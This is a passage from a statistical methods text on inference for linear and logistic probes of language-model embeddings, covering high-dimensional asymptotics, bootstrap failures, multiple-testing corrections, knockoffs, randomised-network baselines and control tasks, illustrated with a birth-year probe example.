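The alternative is to let the number of dimensions grow with the number of examples, holding the dimension ratio $\kappa = p/n$ fixed. *Variance Breakdown of Huber (M)-estimators* (2015) traces this approach to calculations by Andrei Kolmogorov in 1967 and to lectures that the statistician Peter Huber gave in 1972. In *Robust Regression*, Huber (1973) found that approximations in powers of $p/n$ matched simulations well, in most cases down to four observations per parameter, but the birth-year probe has only about two.

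Lei, Bickel and El Karoui (2016), in *Asymptotics For High Dimensional Regression M-Estimates*, compared the two approximations on samples of 50 observations, using a robust alternative to least squares. With normal or moderately heavy-tailed errors, the fixed-ratio approximation was more accurate at every ratio from 0.1 to 0.9. With extremely heavy-tailed (Cauchy) errors, the fixed-dimension approximation was more accurate at low ratios.

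If the embeddings are normally distributed with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the two theories give these variances for a coefficient:

$$\text{fixed dimensions: } \frac{\sigma^2(\Sigma^{-1})_{jj}}{n}, \qquad \text{growing dimensions: } \frac{\sigma^2(\Sigma^{-1})_{jj}}{n-p}$$

The second is larger by a factor of $1/(1-\kappa)$, which is 2.05 for the birth-year probe and 10 when $\kappa = 0.9$. The usual standard error already includes this factor because it uses the sample matrix $(X^\top X)^{-1}$, not the population covariance. The factor matters mainly when deciding how many texts to collect.

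Each coefficient is still consistent in this regime because its variance shrinks as $n-p$ grows, but the coefficient vector as a whole is not. With uncorrelated dimensions of variance 1, the expected sum of squared errors over all the coefficients is about $p\sigma^2/(n-p) = \sigma^2\kappa/(1-\kappa)$, which does not shrink as the sample grows if $\kappa$ stays fixed. More text therefore improves the estimate of the whole vector only if it lowers the dimension ratio $\kappa$.

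### When a coefficient is approximately normal

If the errors are normal, independent and of equal variance, the t-test stays exact for any number of dimensions below $n$. Given the embeddings, each estimated coefficient is the true coefficient plus a weighted sum of normal errors, so it is exactly normal.

Without normal errors, a coefficient is approximately normal only if no single error dominates the weighted sum of errors. Huber showed that every linear combination of the coefficients is approximately normal only if the largest leverage approaches zero. Lei and colleagues point out that this can't happen when $p/n$ is fixed, because the largest leverage is at least the average leverage, which is $p/n$.

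The normal approximation can fail for the fitted value of a training text. The estimation error of this value is $\sum_j h_{ij}\varepsilon_j$, where $h_{ij}$ is the weight of example $j$ in the fitted value of example $i$. If the errors have equal variance $\sigma^2$, the sum has variance $h_i\sigma^2$, where $h_i$ is the text's leverage. The text's own error contributes $h_i^2\sigma^2$, which is a fraction $h_i$ of the total. In the birth-year probe, about half the variance of a fitted value therefore comes from one error. If the target is a 0/1 label, the text's own error can take only two values, so the fitted value is far from normal. An interval for the total attribution of a training text has the same problem. The combinations of coefficients with this problem depend on the sampled embeddings, whereas for a direction fixed in advance, the weights are usually spread over many examples.

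For a single coefficient, Lei and colleagues give a condition that anyone can check. Let $r_{ij}$ again be the part of dimension $j$ that the other dimensions do not linearly predict for example $i$. The coefficient is close to normal if

$$S_j = \frac{\max_i |r_{ij}|}{\sqrt{\sum_i r_{ij}^2}}$$

is close to zero. If the $r_{ij}$ follow a bell curve, $S_j$ is about 0.045 with 8,000 examples, so most coefficients are safe. A sparse autoencoder feature that is active in only three texts is not. If the other features don't predict it, $S_j$ is about $1/\sqrt3 = 0.58$, and the coefficient's error is essentially an average of three errors. With 400 active texts, $S_j$ falls to 0.05.

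When the condition holds and the errors are independent with equal variance, the usual confidence intervals are valid as long as $n-p$ is large and $\sigma^2$ is estimated by dividing the residual sum of squares by $n-p$. Heavy-tailed errors are also a weaker reason to replace OLS than classical theory suggests. For double-exponential errors, minimising absolute errors is optimal in classical theory, but Lei and colleagues note that least squares is more precise when $p/n$ exceeds about 0.3.

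### What the birth-year probe's training loss implies

The same theory predicts how well an OLS probe fits its training data and how well it predicts new data. Training residuals are too small because the fit absorbs part of the errors, while predictions for new examples include the noise in the coefficients. With normally distributed embeddings,

$$\text{training loss} \approx \sigma^2(1-\kappa), \qquad \text{held-out loss} \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{1-\kappa}$$

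The full birth-year probe of Emneby and colleagues had a training loss of 0.0671, which implies an error variance of $0.0671/0.488 = 0.138$. This one number predicts both losses for their 80/20 split, in which 6,400 training prompts give a dimension ratio of 0.64:

| Training prompts | Dimension ratio | Training loss, predicted | Training loss, reported | Held-out loss, predicted | Held-out loss, reported |
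|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 0.51 | used to estimate $\sigma^2$ | 0.0671 | 0.28 | none |
| 6,400 | 0.64 | 0.050 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

Both predictions match, so we should expect this sevenfold gap between training and held-out loss from any OLS probe with this dimension ratio. The gap needs no other explanation, such as a difference between the training and test prompts.

The probe's training fit greatly overstates how well it predicts birth years for new people. It explains 93% of the variance in its 8,000 training targets but should explain only about 72% for new people. The best linear predictor would explain 86% in the population. Even if the targets were random numbers, a probe of this size would explain 51% of their variance in training. With fewer than about 4,750 training prompts, its predictions for new people would be worse than always guessing the average birth year.

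Multiplying the two loss formulas cancels the dimension ratio, so the square root of training loss times held-out loss estimates the error variance $\sigma^2$. In this example, the estimate is $\sqrt{0.05\times0.38} = 0.138$, the same value as before. A reader can use this to recover $\sigma^2$ from the published training and held-out losses of an OLS probe.

The match also suggests that leverage is fairly even across prompts, because the held-out loss would exceed 0.38 if a few prompts had much higher leverage than the rest. But the match is weak evidence for the other conditions, because the formulas depend only on the average error variance, with any curvature counted as error. The losses would be about the same if the errors had unequal variances or a skewed distribution.

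The calculation also shows how close the probe comes to the best linear predictor. In the 8,000-prompt fit, noise in the coefficients adds a variance of about $0.138 \times 1.05 = 0.145$ to the probe's scores, while the best predictor's scores have a variance of 0.862. The two sets of scores should therefore have a correlation of $\sqrt{0.862/(0.862+0.145)} = 0.93$. The weights may agree much less, because the probe's coefficients are noisy along low-variance components.

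### Fewer examples than dimensions

As the number of training examples falls towards the number of dimensions, the held-out loss of OLS grows without limit. When there are fewer examples than dimensions, the coefficients are no longer unique. Lei and colleagues note that inference is then impossible without further assumptions about the coefficients or the data.

The minimum-norm solution that software returns is also biased. It keeps only the part of the true coefficient vector that lies in the span of the training embeddings. If the dimensions are independent and have equal variance, each estimated coefficient averages $n/p$ of its true value, which is 24% with 1,000 texts and 4,096 dimensions.

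### Why standard bootstraps fail

The bootstrap is an alternative to the formulas, but its standard versions can fail when dimensions are many. El Karoui and Purdom (2016), in *Can we trust the bootstrap in high-dimension?*, tested them in favourable conditions, with independent normal regressors, normal errors of equal variance and 500 observations. The standard methods failed to give a valid interval even for one coefficient chosen in advance.

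The residual bootstrap keeps the embeddings and creates new targets by adding randomly drawn residuals to the fitted values. At dimension ratio $\kappa$, the residuals have only $1-\kappa$ times the variance of the errors, so the intervals are too narrow. Nominal 95% intervals missed the true coefficient 10–15% of the time at $\kappa = 0.3$ and about 20% of the time at $\kappa = 0.5$. For least squares, dividing each residual by $\sqrt{1-h_i}$ before resampling fixed the problem.

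The pairs bootstrap, which draws whole examples with replacement, instead overestimates the variance. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, so the refitted probe has a higher dimension ratio than the original and noisier coefficients. At a ratio of 0.5, the estimated variance was about three times the true variance, so the intervals were 80% wider than necessary and almost always contained the true coefficient. When the regressors had some unusually long vectors, the intervals were up to 3.5 times the correct width. Above a ratio of 0.63, the resampled design matrix generally lacks full rank. This would happen with the 6,400 training prompts of the birth-year split, since a resample would contain only about 4,050 distinct prompts for 4,097 columns. The block bootstrap raises the ratio in the same way, because each resample leaves out about 37% of the documents.

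The jackknife, which refits the probe without each example in turn, overestimates the variance by a factor of $1/(1-\kappa)$ when the regressors are normal. El Karoui and Purdom also found example weights that made the pairs bootstrap accurate, but these weights depend on the distribution of the regressors. At $\kappa = 0.5$, changing the weighting parameter from 0.92 to 0.95 made the estimated variance about 30% too large.

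For an OLS probe with many dimensions, the usual standard error formula is valid when the error variances are equal, but the standard bootstraps are wrong even then, despite their reputation for needing fewer assumptions. If the variances are unequal, robust standard errors designed for a high ratio of dimensions to observations are a better choice.

### Bias in unpenalised logistic probes

When the number of dimensions is large relative to the number of examples, logistic regression gives biased coefficients as well as inaccurate standard errors. OLS coefficients depend linearly on the errors, so the errors cancel on average. A logistic fit is nonlinear and can fit noise in the labels by making its coefficients larger and its predictions more confident.

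In *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, Sur and Candès (2018) derive the size of this bias for independent normal regressors. Their main example has 4,000 observations and 800 regressors, a dimension ratio of 0.2, and true log-odds with a variance of 5. The second row below is for a regressor whose true coefficient is zero.

| | Classical theory | Ratio 0.1 | Ratio 0.2 |
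|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate ÷ true coefficient | 1 | 1.17 | 1.50 |
| Standard deviation of the estimate | 2.66 | 3.35 | 4.75 |

At a ratio of 0.2, a text with a true probability of 0.88 (log-odds of 2) would typically get an estimate of about 0.95 (log-odds of about 3). Tests at the 5% level rejected a true null hypothesis 10.8% of the time. The error was worse for small p-values. Those below 0.0001 occurred about 14 times as often as they should have, which is a serious problem for anyone who tests thousands of dimensions.

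The inflation factor is the same for every coefficient, so the ratios between attributions stay roughly intact. The factor depends only on the dimension ratio and the variance of the true log-odds. Sur and Candès propose estimating that variance by fitting ever smaller subsamples until a linear boundary separates the two classes perfectly, then using the estimate to correct the coefficients and tests. Their corrected test rejected 5.0% of the time at a dimension ratio of 0.1. The theory also worked in simulations with regressors limited to the values 0, 1 and 2. Zhao, Sur and Candès extended it to correlated normal regressors in 2022. *An Adaptively Resized Parametric Bootstrap for Inference in High-dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2022) offers another remedy, which rescales the estimated coefficients before simulating new labels from them.

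At higher ratios of dimensions to examples, a linear boundary may separate the classes perfectly. The logistic coefficients then grow without limit, so there is no finite estimate to correct. In large samples with normal regressors, this happens above a ratio of one half even if the labels are coin flips, and at lower ratios if the labels are predictable. A logistic probe with 4,096 dimensions and 8,000 examples is past this limit. Researchers may not notice, because scikit-learn's logistic regression applies a squared penalty by default and always returns finite coefficients, whose size then depends on the penalty.

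### The variability of concept activation vectors

For one kind of penalised logistic probe, researchers have proved asymptotic normality. A concept activation vector is the direction that a linear classifier finds when it separates examples of a concept, such as striped objects or positive adjectives, from randomly chosen examples. A different random set gives a different vector. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, study how much the vector varies as the number $N$ of random examples grows while the concept examples stay fixed. This setting is called infinite imbalance, because one class becomes infinitely larger than the other. They prove that

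$$\sqrt N(\beta_N - \beta_\infty) \to N(0, \Sigma)$$

Here $\beta_N$ is the coefficient vector of a logistic regression with a squared penalty, $\beta_\infty$ is its limit and $\Sigma$ is a covariance matrix. The variance of $\beta_N$ therefore shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. The theorem requires that random examples surround the average concept example in every direction and that their distribution have light tails. It also assumes that the intercept falls at the right rate and that $\beta_N$ is consistent, meaning that it converges to a limit.

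Experiments on images, tables, text and combined image–text models agreed with the $1/N$ rate for $N$ between 10 and 300. The text models included the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2. The difference between the two class averages is a simpler estimator with the same rate, and it gave the most stable vectors for a given amount of computation.

The TCAV score, a popular measure based on these vectors, behaves differently. It is the share of a class's inputs for which a small step along the vector raises the model's score for that class. In many experiments, its variance stopped falling as $N$ grew. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to inputs whose sensitivity to the concept is so close to zero that a tiny change in the vector flips its sign. They recommend averaging the score over several independent random sets.

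The $1/N$ result leaves out the choice of concept examples, which is often the larger source of uncertainty. Suppose the probe is the difference of class averages, with 50 concept examples and 300 random ones, and both classes have the same covariance matrix. The variance is then proportional to $1/50 + 1/300$. The 86% of it that comes from the concept examples would remain even with unlimited random examples. A narrow interval around $\beta_\infty$ therefore describes the concept only as those 50 examples represent it. The theorem also assumes a fixed number of dimensions, so it doesn't address the problems of a high dimension ratio.

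### What ridge and lasso give up

Penalties make coefficients less variable by biasing them, and the birth-year losses show both effects. On held-out prompts, OLS had a loss of 0.38, of which 0.138 is error variance and about 0.24 comes from noise in the coefficients. Ridge had a held-out loss of 0.28, only about 0.14 above the error variance. Its training loss was almost the same, at 0.27, so nearly all of that excess must be bias.

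An ordinary t-test assumes that the estimate is centred on the true coefficient, so it fails under this bias. But for a single principal component, ridge shrinks the coefficient and its standard error by the same factor, so their ratio is still a valid test of whether the true coefficient is zero. If it isn't zero, an interval around the ridge estimate would still be shifted toward zero.

When embedding dimensions are correlated, even the test of whether a ridge coefficient is zero fails. Suppose two dimensions have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and the target depends only on the second, with a coefficient of 1. With 8,000 examples and a ridge penalty of 10,000, the expected coefficients are 0.23 and 0.36 instead of 0 and 1, because ridge moves weight from the second dimension to the first. If the error variance is 0.14, the standard error of the first coefficient is about 0.002, so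 the irrelevant dimension would almost always be significant in a t-test. Lei and colleagues note that in high dimensions this bias is as hard to derive as the variance, so we can't simply subtract it.

Lasso estimates are also not normally distributed. Over repeated samples, an estimate is exactly zero in some samples and a shrunken non-zero number in the others. Refitting OLS to the selected dimensions on the same data doesn't help, because the lasso chose them for their strong relation to the target in those data, which biases the new coefficients. Selecting dimensions on one half of the texts and fitting OLS on the other half avoids this bias, but each coefficient is then estimated with only the other selected dimensions held fixed.

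### Debiased estimates and the sparsity they assume

Debiased estimators try to correct a lasso coefficient so that it is approximately normal around the true value. Zhang and Zhang, and separately van de Geer and colleagues, published the standard versions in 2014. The method first regresses dimension $j$ on all the others by lasso and keeps the residuals $z_{ij}$. It then uses them to find what the original lasso fit left unexplained along that dimension:

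$$\hat b_j = \hat\beta_j^{\text{lasso}} + \frac{\sum_i z_{ij}\,(y_i - x_i^\top\hat\beta^{\text{lasso}})}{\sum_i z_{ij}\,x_{ij}}$$

If the $z_{ij}$ were exactly uncorrelated with every other dimension, the correction would remove all the bias and $\hat b_j$ would equal the OLS coefficient. With more dimensions than examples, this is generally impossible, so some bias remains. It is negligible only if the lasso has estimated the other coefficients well. The usual condition is sparsity, meaning that the number of non-zero coefficients must be small compared with $\sqrt n/\log p$.

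For 8,000 examples and 4,096 dimensions, $\sqrt n/\log p$ is about 11, so the target should depend on only a handful of dimensions. With a million independent tokens, the ratio is about 120. Sur and Candès call the sparsity assumed in work on penalised methods "extreme".

The birth-year data don't look this sparse, since roughly a hundred principal components have a detectable covariance with birth year. Principal components are uncorrelated, so each of these also has a non-zero coefficient in the best linear predictor. There is no more reason to expect sparse coefficients on the original embedding dimensions, because the axes of the residual stream are largely arbitrary.

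The version by van de Geer and colleagues also assumes that each dimension depends on only a few others. LayerNorm output violates this assumption because its identity makes each dimension depend on all the others.

Sparsity is more plausible for sparse autoencoder features, since a concept may correspond to only a few of them. But with a million features and 8,000 texts, $\sqrt n/\log p$ is only about 6. The concept would have to involve fewer features than that, which may not hold because autoencoders often split one concept among several related features. When there are more examples than dimensions and the errors are well behaved, OLS gives valid intervals for single coefficients without sparsity. Collecting more texts is therefore usually safer than assuming that most coefficients are zero.

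## Significance tests: many coefficients, chosen layers and untrained networks

A coefficient's t-statistic tests whether the coefficient is zero in a regression that also includes every other dimension. A dimension can therefore fail the test because it is unrelated to the target or because other dimensions carry the same information. An F-test covers a group of $q$ coefficients at once. The researcher refits the probe without those dimensions and compares the residual sums of squares (RSS):

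$$F = \frac{(\mathrm{RSS}_{\text{without}} - \mathrm{RSS}_{\text{with}})/q}{\mathrm{RSS}_{\text{with}}/(n-p)}$$

If all $q$ coefficients are zero, $F$ is about 1 on average.

When dimensions are collinear, their coefficients can be jointly significant even if none is significant individually. Suppose two dimensions have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.95, the error variance is 1, and 100 texts give an estimate of 0.2 for each coefficient. Each standard error is 0.32, so both t-statistics are 0.62, but the F-statistic for the pair is 7.8, with a p-value of 0.0007. The sum of the coefficients is estimated precisely (0.4, with a standard error of 0.10), but its division between them is not, because the two dimensions usually rise and fall together.

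A single coefficient can also be significant when the joint $F$-test is not. If one of 100 uncorrelated dimensions has a t-statistic of 4 and the rest are noise, $F$ is about 1.15, below the 5% threshold of 1.24. For all 4,096 dimensions of the birth-year probe, $F$ is about 13, which is overwhelming evidence of a linear relation to birth year but doesn't show which coefficients are nonzero.

### Thousands of tests at once

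A test at the 5% level rejects a true null hypothesis 5% of the time. If all 4,096 slopes of a probe were zero, about 205 would still be significant on average. Testing every layer of a 32-layer model, or several token positions, multiplies that number:

| Coefficients tested | Number of tests | Expected false positives at 5% | Bonferroni threshold for \|t\| |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 4,096 | 205 | 4.37 |
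| 32 layers | 131,072 | 6,554 | 5.08 |
| 32 layers, 5 positions | 655,360 | 32,768 | 5.38 |

Correlation between the tests makes the number of false positives vary more from one dataset to the next, but doesn't change these averages. Wrong standard errors can shift the averages themselves. In the birth-year probe, HC0's rejection rate of 17% would give about 700 false positives per layer.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. This keeps the probability of any false positive at or below 5%, however the tests depend on each other, because the chance that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their chances. The correction is stricter than necessary when the tests have strong positive dependence. If all 4,096 tests always agreed, an uncorrected threshold would be enough. With the correction for 4,096 tests, a coefficient's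 true value must be 5.2 standard errors from zero, instead of 2.8, for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That takes about 3.5 times as many texts if texts greatly outnumber dimensions.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH) controls the false discovery rate (FDR), the average share of false positives among the rejected hypotheses, at a target level $q$. It sorts the $m$ p-values, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $qk/m$, and rejects the $k$ hypotheses with the smallest p-values. For p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.028, 0.2 and 0.6 and a $q$ of 5%, the thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. BH rejects three hypotheses, while Bonferroni, which compares every p-value with 0.01, rejects one.

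Dependence is a bigger problem for BH. Fithian and Lei (2020), in *Conditional calibration for false discovery rate control under dependence*, explain that BH's guarantee holds for independent tests and for tests with a certain kind of positive dependence. Correlated two-sided tests do not meet this positive dependence condition. A probe's t-tests are two-sided, and its coefficient estimates are correlated whenever the embedding dimensions are. Coefficient estimates on principal components are uncorrelated, so their t-tests meet the condition if the errors are normal with equal variance.

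BH can fail to control the FDR for correlated two-sided normal tests, although statisticians widely believed otherwise for twenty years. Dobriban (2026), in *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR*, proved this with a counterexample found by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro. In it, the FDR exceeds 1.04% at a nominal level of 1%, because a shared random factor pushes the true nulls one way and the real effects the other. Lei (2026), in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?*, proved that the worst-case FDR is at least 6.3% at a nominal 5% and 12.1% at a nominal 10%.

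The proved upper limits on the false discovery rate (FDR) of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH) are much higher than the nominal 5%. Under arbitrary dependence, the FDR is at most the nominal level times $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1m$, where $m$ is the number of tests. For 4,096 tests, this is 8.9 × 5%, or 44%. *Uniform FDR consistency of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure under Gaussian dependence* (Wei, 2026) proves a limit for normally distributed test statistics that doesn't depend on the number of tests and is 41% here. The known counterexamples are artificial and exceed the nominal level only modestly, so BH probably keeps the FDR close to the nominal level in most probes, but this is unproven.

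A researcher who wants a guarantee can run BH at 5% ÷ 8.9 = 0.56% (the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction). Wei's limit would require a lower level, 0.32%, and is better only above about three million tests. Fithian and Lei offer a less conservative alternative for linear regression, where the embeddings determine the correlations between the estimates. Their method uses these correlations to set a separate threshold for each coefficient, and in their experiments it found about as many effects as BH.

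### Choosing a layer or features before the test

Corrections for multiple tests work only if they account for every test, including those run during exploration. Suppose a researcher tests a probe at each of 32 layers and reports the lowest p-value. If the target is unrelated to the embeddings and the layers are independent, that p-value will be below 0.05 in 81% of datasets. Neighbouring layers are strongly correlated, so the actual figure is lower, but still above 5%.

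Selecting features has a stronger effect. If the target is pure noise and a researcher keeps the ten of 4,096 uncorrelated dimensions that correlate most with it, all ten will typically have t-statistics above about 3 in absolute value. A joint F-test of the ten gives an F-statistic of about 11, compared with a threshold of about 3 for p = 0.001.

Sample splitting fixes this, as it does for dimensions chosen by the lasso. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) selected features on 7,063 prompts, applying BH within each task, and used a separate 1,755 prompts for every later estimate. Related examples must stay in the same part of the split.

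Splitting the data makes the estimates less precise. If a coefficient's expected t-statistic is 3 on all the data, it is 2.1 on half, and the chance of detecting the coefficient at the 5% level falls from 85% to 56%. With many dimensions, splitting can make the test impossible. Half of the 8,000 birth-year prompts is 4,000, too few to fit 4,097 columns, so the full probe couldn't be tested on either half. The result also depends on which examples fall in which part.

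Selective inference uses all the data for both selection and testing, and adjusts the p-value for the selection. Suppose a researcher tests a coefficient only if its t-statistic exceeds 2 in absolute value. If the true coefficient is zero, the t-statistic has a 4.55% chance of exceeding 2 in absolute value and a 1.24% chance of exceeding 2.5. The adjusted p-value for a t-statistic of 2.5 is therefore 0.0124/0.0455 = 0.27, and significance at the 5% level requires a t-statistic of at least 3.05.

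This calculation needs an exact description of the selection rule, which is hard to give if the researcher looked at plots and changed the prompts during the analysis. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) adds that existing methods rely on normal errors and test coefficients in a regression on the selected features alone, so the hypothesis itself depends on the selection.

If the claim is only that some layer predicts the target, a permutation test is simpler. The researcher repeatedly shuffles the labels, reruns the entire search over layers and records the best score each time. The researcher then compares the best score on the real labels with the best scores on shuffled labels, which were selected by the same search.

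### Knockoffs for sparse autoencoder features

Knockoffs combine selection and error control in one step. For each feature, the researcher generates a synthetic copy that has the same relations to the other features but is drawn without looking at the target. A model fitted to the features and copies together then shows how large a coefficient an irrelevant feature can get. The usual statistic is the difference in size between the two coefficients:

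$$W_j = |\hat\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

For an irrelevant feature, $W_j$ is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of features with $W_j \leq -t$ therefore estimates how many irrelevant ones have $W_j \geq t$. The procedure selects every feature above the smallest $t$ that satisfies

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j: W_j \leq -t\}}{\max(1,\, \#\{j: W_j \geq t\})} \leq q$$

Model-X knockoffs, the version by Candès and colleagues, control the FDR with any number of features and any relation between features and target, including a curved one, but they require independent examples and a known joint distribution of the features. An older version treats the features as fixed and doesn't need their distribution, but it assumes a linear model with normal errors of equal variance and requires at least twice as many examples as features. The birth-year probe has 8,000 prompts for 4,096 dimensions,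 slightly fewer than the 8,192 required, although a nearly exact extension covers such cases.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied model-X knockoffs to the sentiment of film reviews. Enkhbayar took a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, a small open language model, and kept the 512 features with the highest average activation on 4,096 sentences. Enkhbayar then generated knockoff copies of these features and fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty. At a target FDR of 10%, the procedure selected 129 features. The selection rule implies that at most 11 features had knockoff statistics at least as far below zero as the selection threshold was above it, so there is clearly some signal among the 129.

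The copies, however, came from a normal distribution with a covariance matrix estimated on the same sentences. Sparse autoencoder features are far from normal. One of the highest-ranked is active in only 5% of sentences, whereas a normal copy is non-zero in every sentence and negative in some. In *Robust inference with knockoffs*, Barber, Candès and Samworth (2018) prove that the FDR can exceed its target by an amount that grows with the error in each feature's estimated distribution given the others. They also point to cases with heavy-tailed features where matching only means and covariances fails to control the FDR. Their theory assumes that the estimated distribution doesn't depend on the data being tested. For a related method, the conditional randomization test, *ARK* (2023) cites a proof that learning the distribution from the same sample loses error control for some test statistics.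 This is easier to fix for language models than in most fields, because a researcher can estimate the distribution of the features from any amount of unlabelled text.

Enkhbayar also draws conclusions that the procedure doesn't support. An FDR of 10% is an average over repeated analyses, so it doesn't mean that at most 10% of these 129 features are false. The other 75% aren't necessarily noise, since a weak but real feature can miss the threshold. The selected features had 5.4 times the average $|W_j|$ of the others, but selecting features for their large $W_j$ would produce a gap even in pure noise. The reported accuracy of 77.4% was measured on the training sentences.

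### Coefficients in an untrained network

All these methods test whether a feature or embedding is related to the target. Embeddings from an untrained network can pass such a test. The network gives each word its own random vector, so the average vector of a review contains information about which words the review uses. A probe can learn that some of those words are common in negative reviews, even though the network has no representation of sentiment.

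*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 study in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. Their analysis did not correct for multiple tests, and it found voxels that appeared to respond to the photographs. The 2025 paper reproduces this effect in BERT with all its weights randomised. It averages the token embeddings in each of 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews, then correlates the principal components at each layer with sentiment. The paper deliberately applies no correction for multiple tests, and many of the correlations are significant at the 5% level. According to the paper, Bonferroni or BH should remove these results. A probe on the same embeddings also predicts sentiment better than chance on held-out sentences, and correcting for multiple tests does not remove that result.

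The proposed remedy is to compare the trained network with $B$ randomised versions of itself. With $T$ as the probe's score, the p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \geq T_{\text{trained}}\}}{B+1}$$

The test is valid for any $B$, which only limits how small the p-value can be. With 20 random networks the minimum is 0.048, and with 100 it is 0.0099. The paper used 100 in three experiments, all with 10-fold cross-validation:

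| Target | Data | Compared with guessing | Compared with randomised networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, BERT | 1,000 sentences | All layers better, large effects | No layer significantly better |
| Part of speech, BERT | 500 sentences | Better, with a peak in the middle layers | Only middle layers significantly better, much smaller effects |
| Latitude and longitude, Pythia-160M | Place names | R² of 0.45 at layer 0, Z ≈ 100 | Final layers better, Z ≈ 25 |

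BERT may still represent sentiment despite this result. Its embeddings have 768 dimensions and each fold leaves 900 training sentences, so the coefficients are noisy and real differences are hard to detect. The trained network's advantage did grow in the later layers. The paper similarly warns that the layers that failed the part-of-speech test still contain this information, but much of it comes from the token embeddings and would survive random layers too.

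The third experiment repeats part of a study by Gurnee and Tegmark, who found that linear probes could recover the locations of places from language models. Its null hypothesis is different because only the transformer blocks are random, while the token embeddings remain trained. Those embeddings alone give an R² of about 0.45. Random blocks reduce it to about 0.38 by the last layer, while trained blocks do slightly better than random ones at first and clearly better by the end. The trained blocks therefore add spatial information, but most of what a probe finds is already in the token embeddings. A Z of 25 means that the gain is large relative to the differences between random networks. Those differences may be tiny, so Z doesn't measure the size of the gain itself.

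A null hypothesis can also be too easy to reject. *PhysSAE* (2026) probes networks trained to solve differential equations for physical concepts that vary smoothly over space and time. Shuffling a concept's values across grid points destroys this smoothness, so every concept passed the permutation test with a Z above 5. The study instead requires a score above the 95th percentile of scores from untrained networks and networks trained on other equations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests random rotations of the embeddings as one null. Rotation doesn't change the predictions of an OLS or ridge probe, so this null can test a claim about individual axes but not one about accuracy.

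### Four kinds of failure and five objections

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sorts the errors of interpretability research into four types:

- Estimation error covers noise from the choice of data or random seed, and missing corrections for multiple tests.
- Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly, as when a probe is linear and the relation is curved.
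- Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well, as with the coefficients of a rank-deficient probe.
- A mismatch between estimand and claim occurs when a researcher measures one thing and claims another, such as reporting that a probe can decode a concept as evidence that the network computes it.

The randomised BERT example combines estimation error and mismatch. The paper describes non-identifiability as the deepest problem because better statistics can't solve it. Suppose a network copies its input to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. Explanations that include only A, only B or both units all predict the output perfectly. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 rules out the explanation with only B, but in a large network researchers don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish the explanations.

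The paper also answers several opposing views. Some people expect better methods to solve the problem, but the paper argues that many recent improvements, such as random baselines and limits on a probe's capacity, are themselves statistical remedies. Realists hold that a network implements one true algorithm. The paper accepts that they may be right, but notes that evidence is still needed to identify that algorithm. Others would choose the simplest explanation, which doesn't help in the example above because A and B are equally simple. Still others treat explanations as descriptive statistics without causal content. The paper finds this adequate for observational claims, but not for claims that a component performs a step of the computation.

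The last, pragmatic objection is that an explanation is good if it is useful. The paper replies that a benchmark of usefulness can also give misleading results without a null hypothesis or an estimate of uncertainty. This reply is weaker for monitors, which only need to predict well. If a probe on a random network caught deceptive text equally well, the monitor would still work, but the claim that it detects something the model learned would fail. The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses.

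### Control tasks

An earlier approach randomises the labels instead of the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, assigned every distinct word a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn this control task only by recognising words and memorising their labels. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. They tested linear probes on two layers of ELMo, a 2018 language model, and on an untrained network that received ELMo's word embeddings:

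| Embeddings | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

A probe on ELMo's second layer is barely more accurate than one on the untrained network. But memorising words is harder from the second layer, so its probe must rely more on something other than word identity. Selectivity also depends on the type of probe. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% on ELMo's first layer but also 92.8% on the control task, so its selectivity was only 4.5 percentage points.

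Researchers still use control tasks, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), but they disagree about how to interpret them. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks remove the ambiguity of natural language, since "love" can be a noun or a verb but has only one control label. The best solution to a control task is therefore a lookup table. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy drops substantially on a random model, so control accuracy measures the embeddings as well as the probe's capacity to memorise.

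The random labels must be assigned to words, not to individual examples. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained a probe with an attention mechanism to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to multiple-choice questions. This probe reached 88% accuracy, compared with 32% for a linear probe. The same kind of probe did no better than chance when trained on random labels, which the paper takes as evidence that the probe reads out information and doesn't compute the answer itself. But if each question gets its own random label, no probe can predict the labels of new questions better than chance, however much computation it performs.

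### Significant and negligible

In a large enough sample, even a correlation of 0.01 is significant, so the size of an effect needs its own measure. Dimension $j$ explains the following share of the variance that the other dimensions leave unexplained in the sample:

$$\frac{t_j^2}{t_j^2 + n - p}$$

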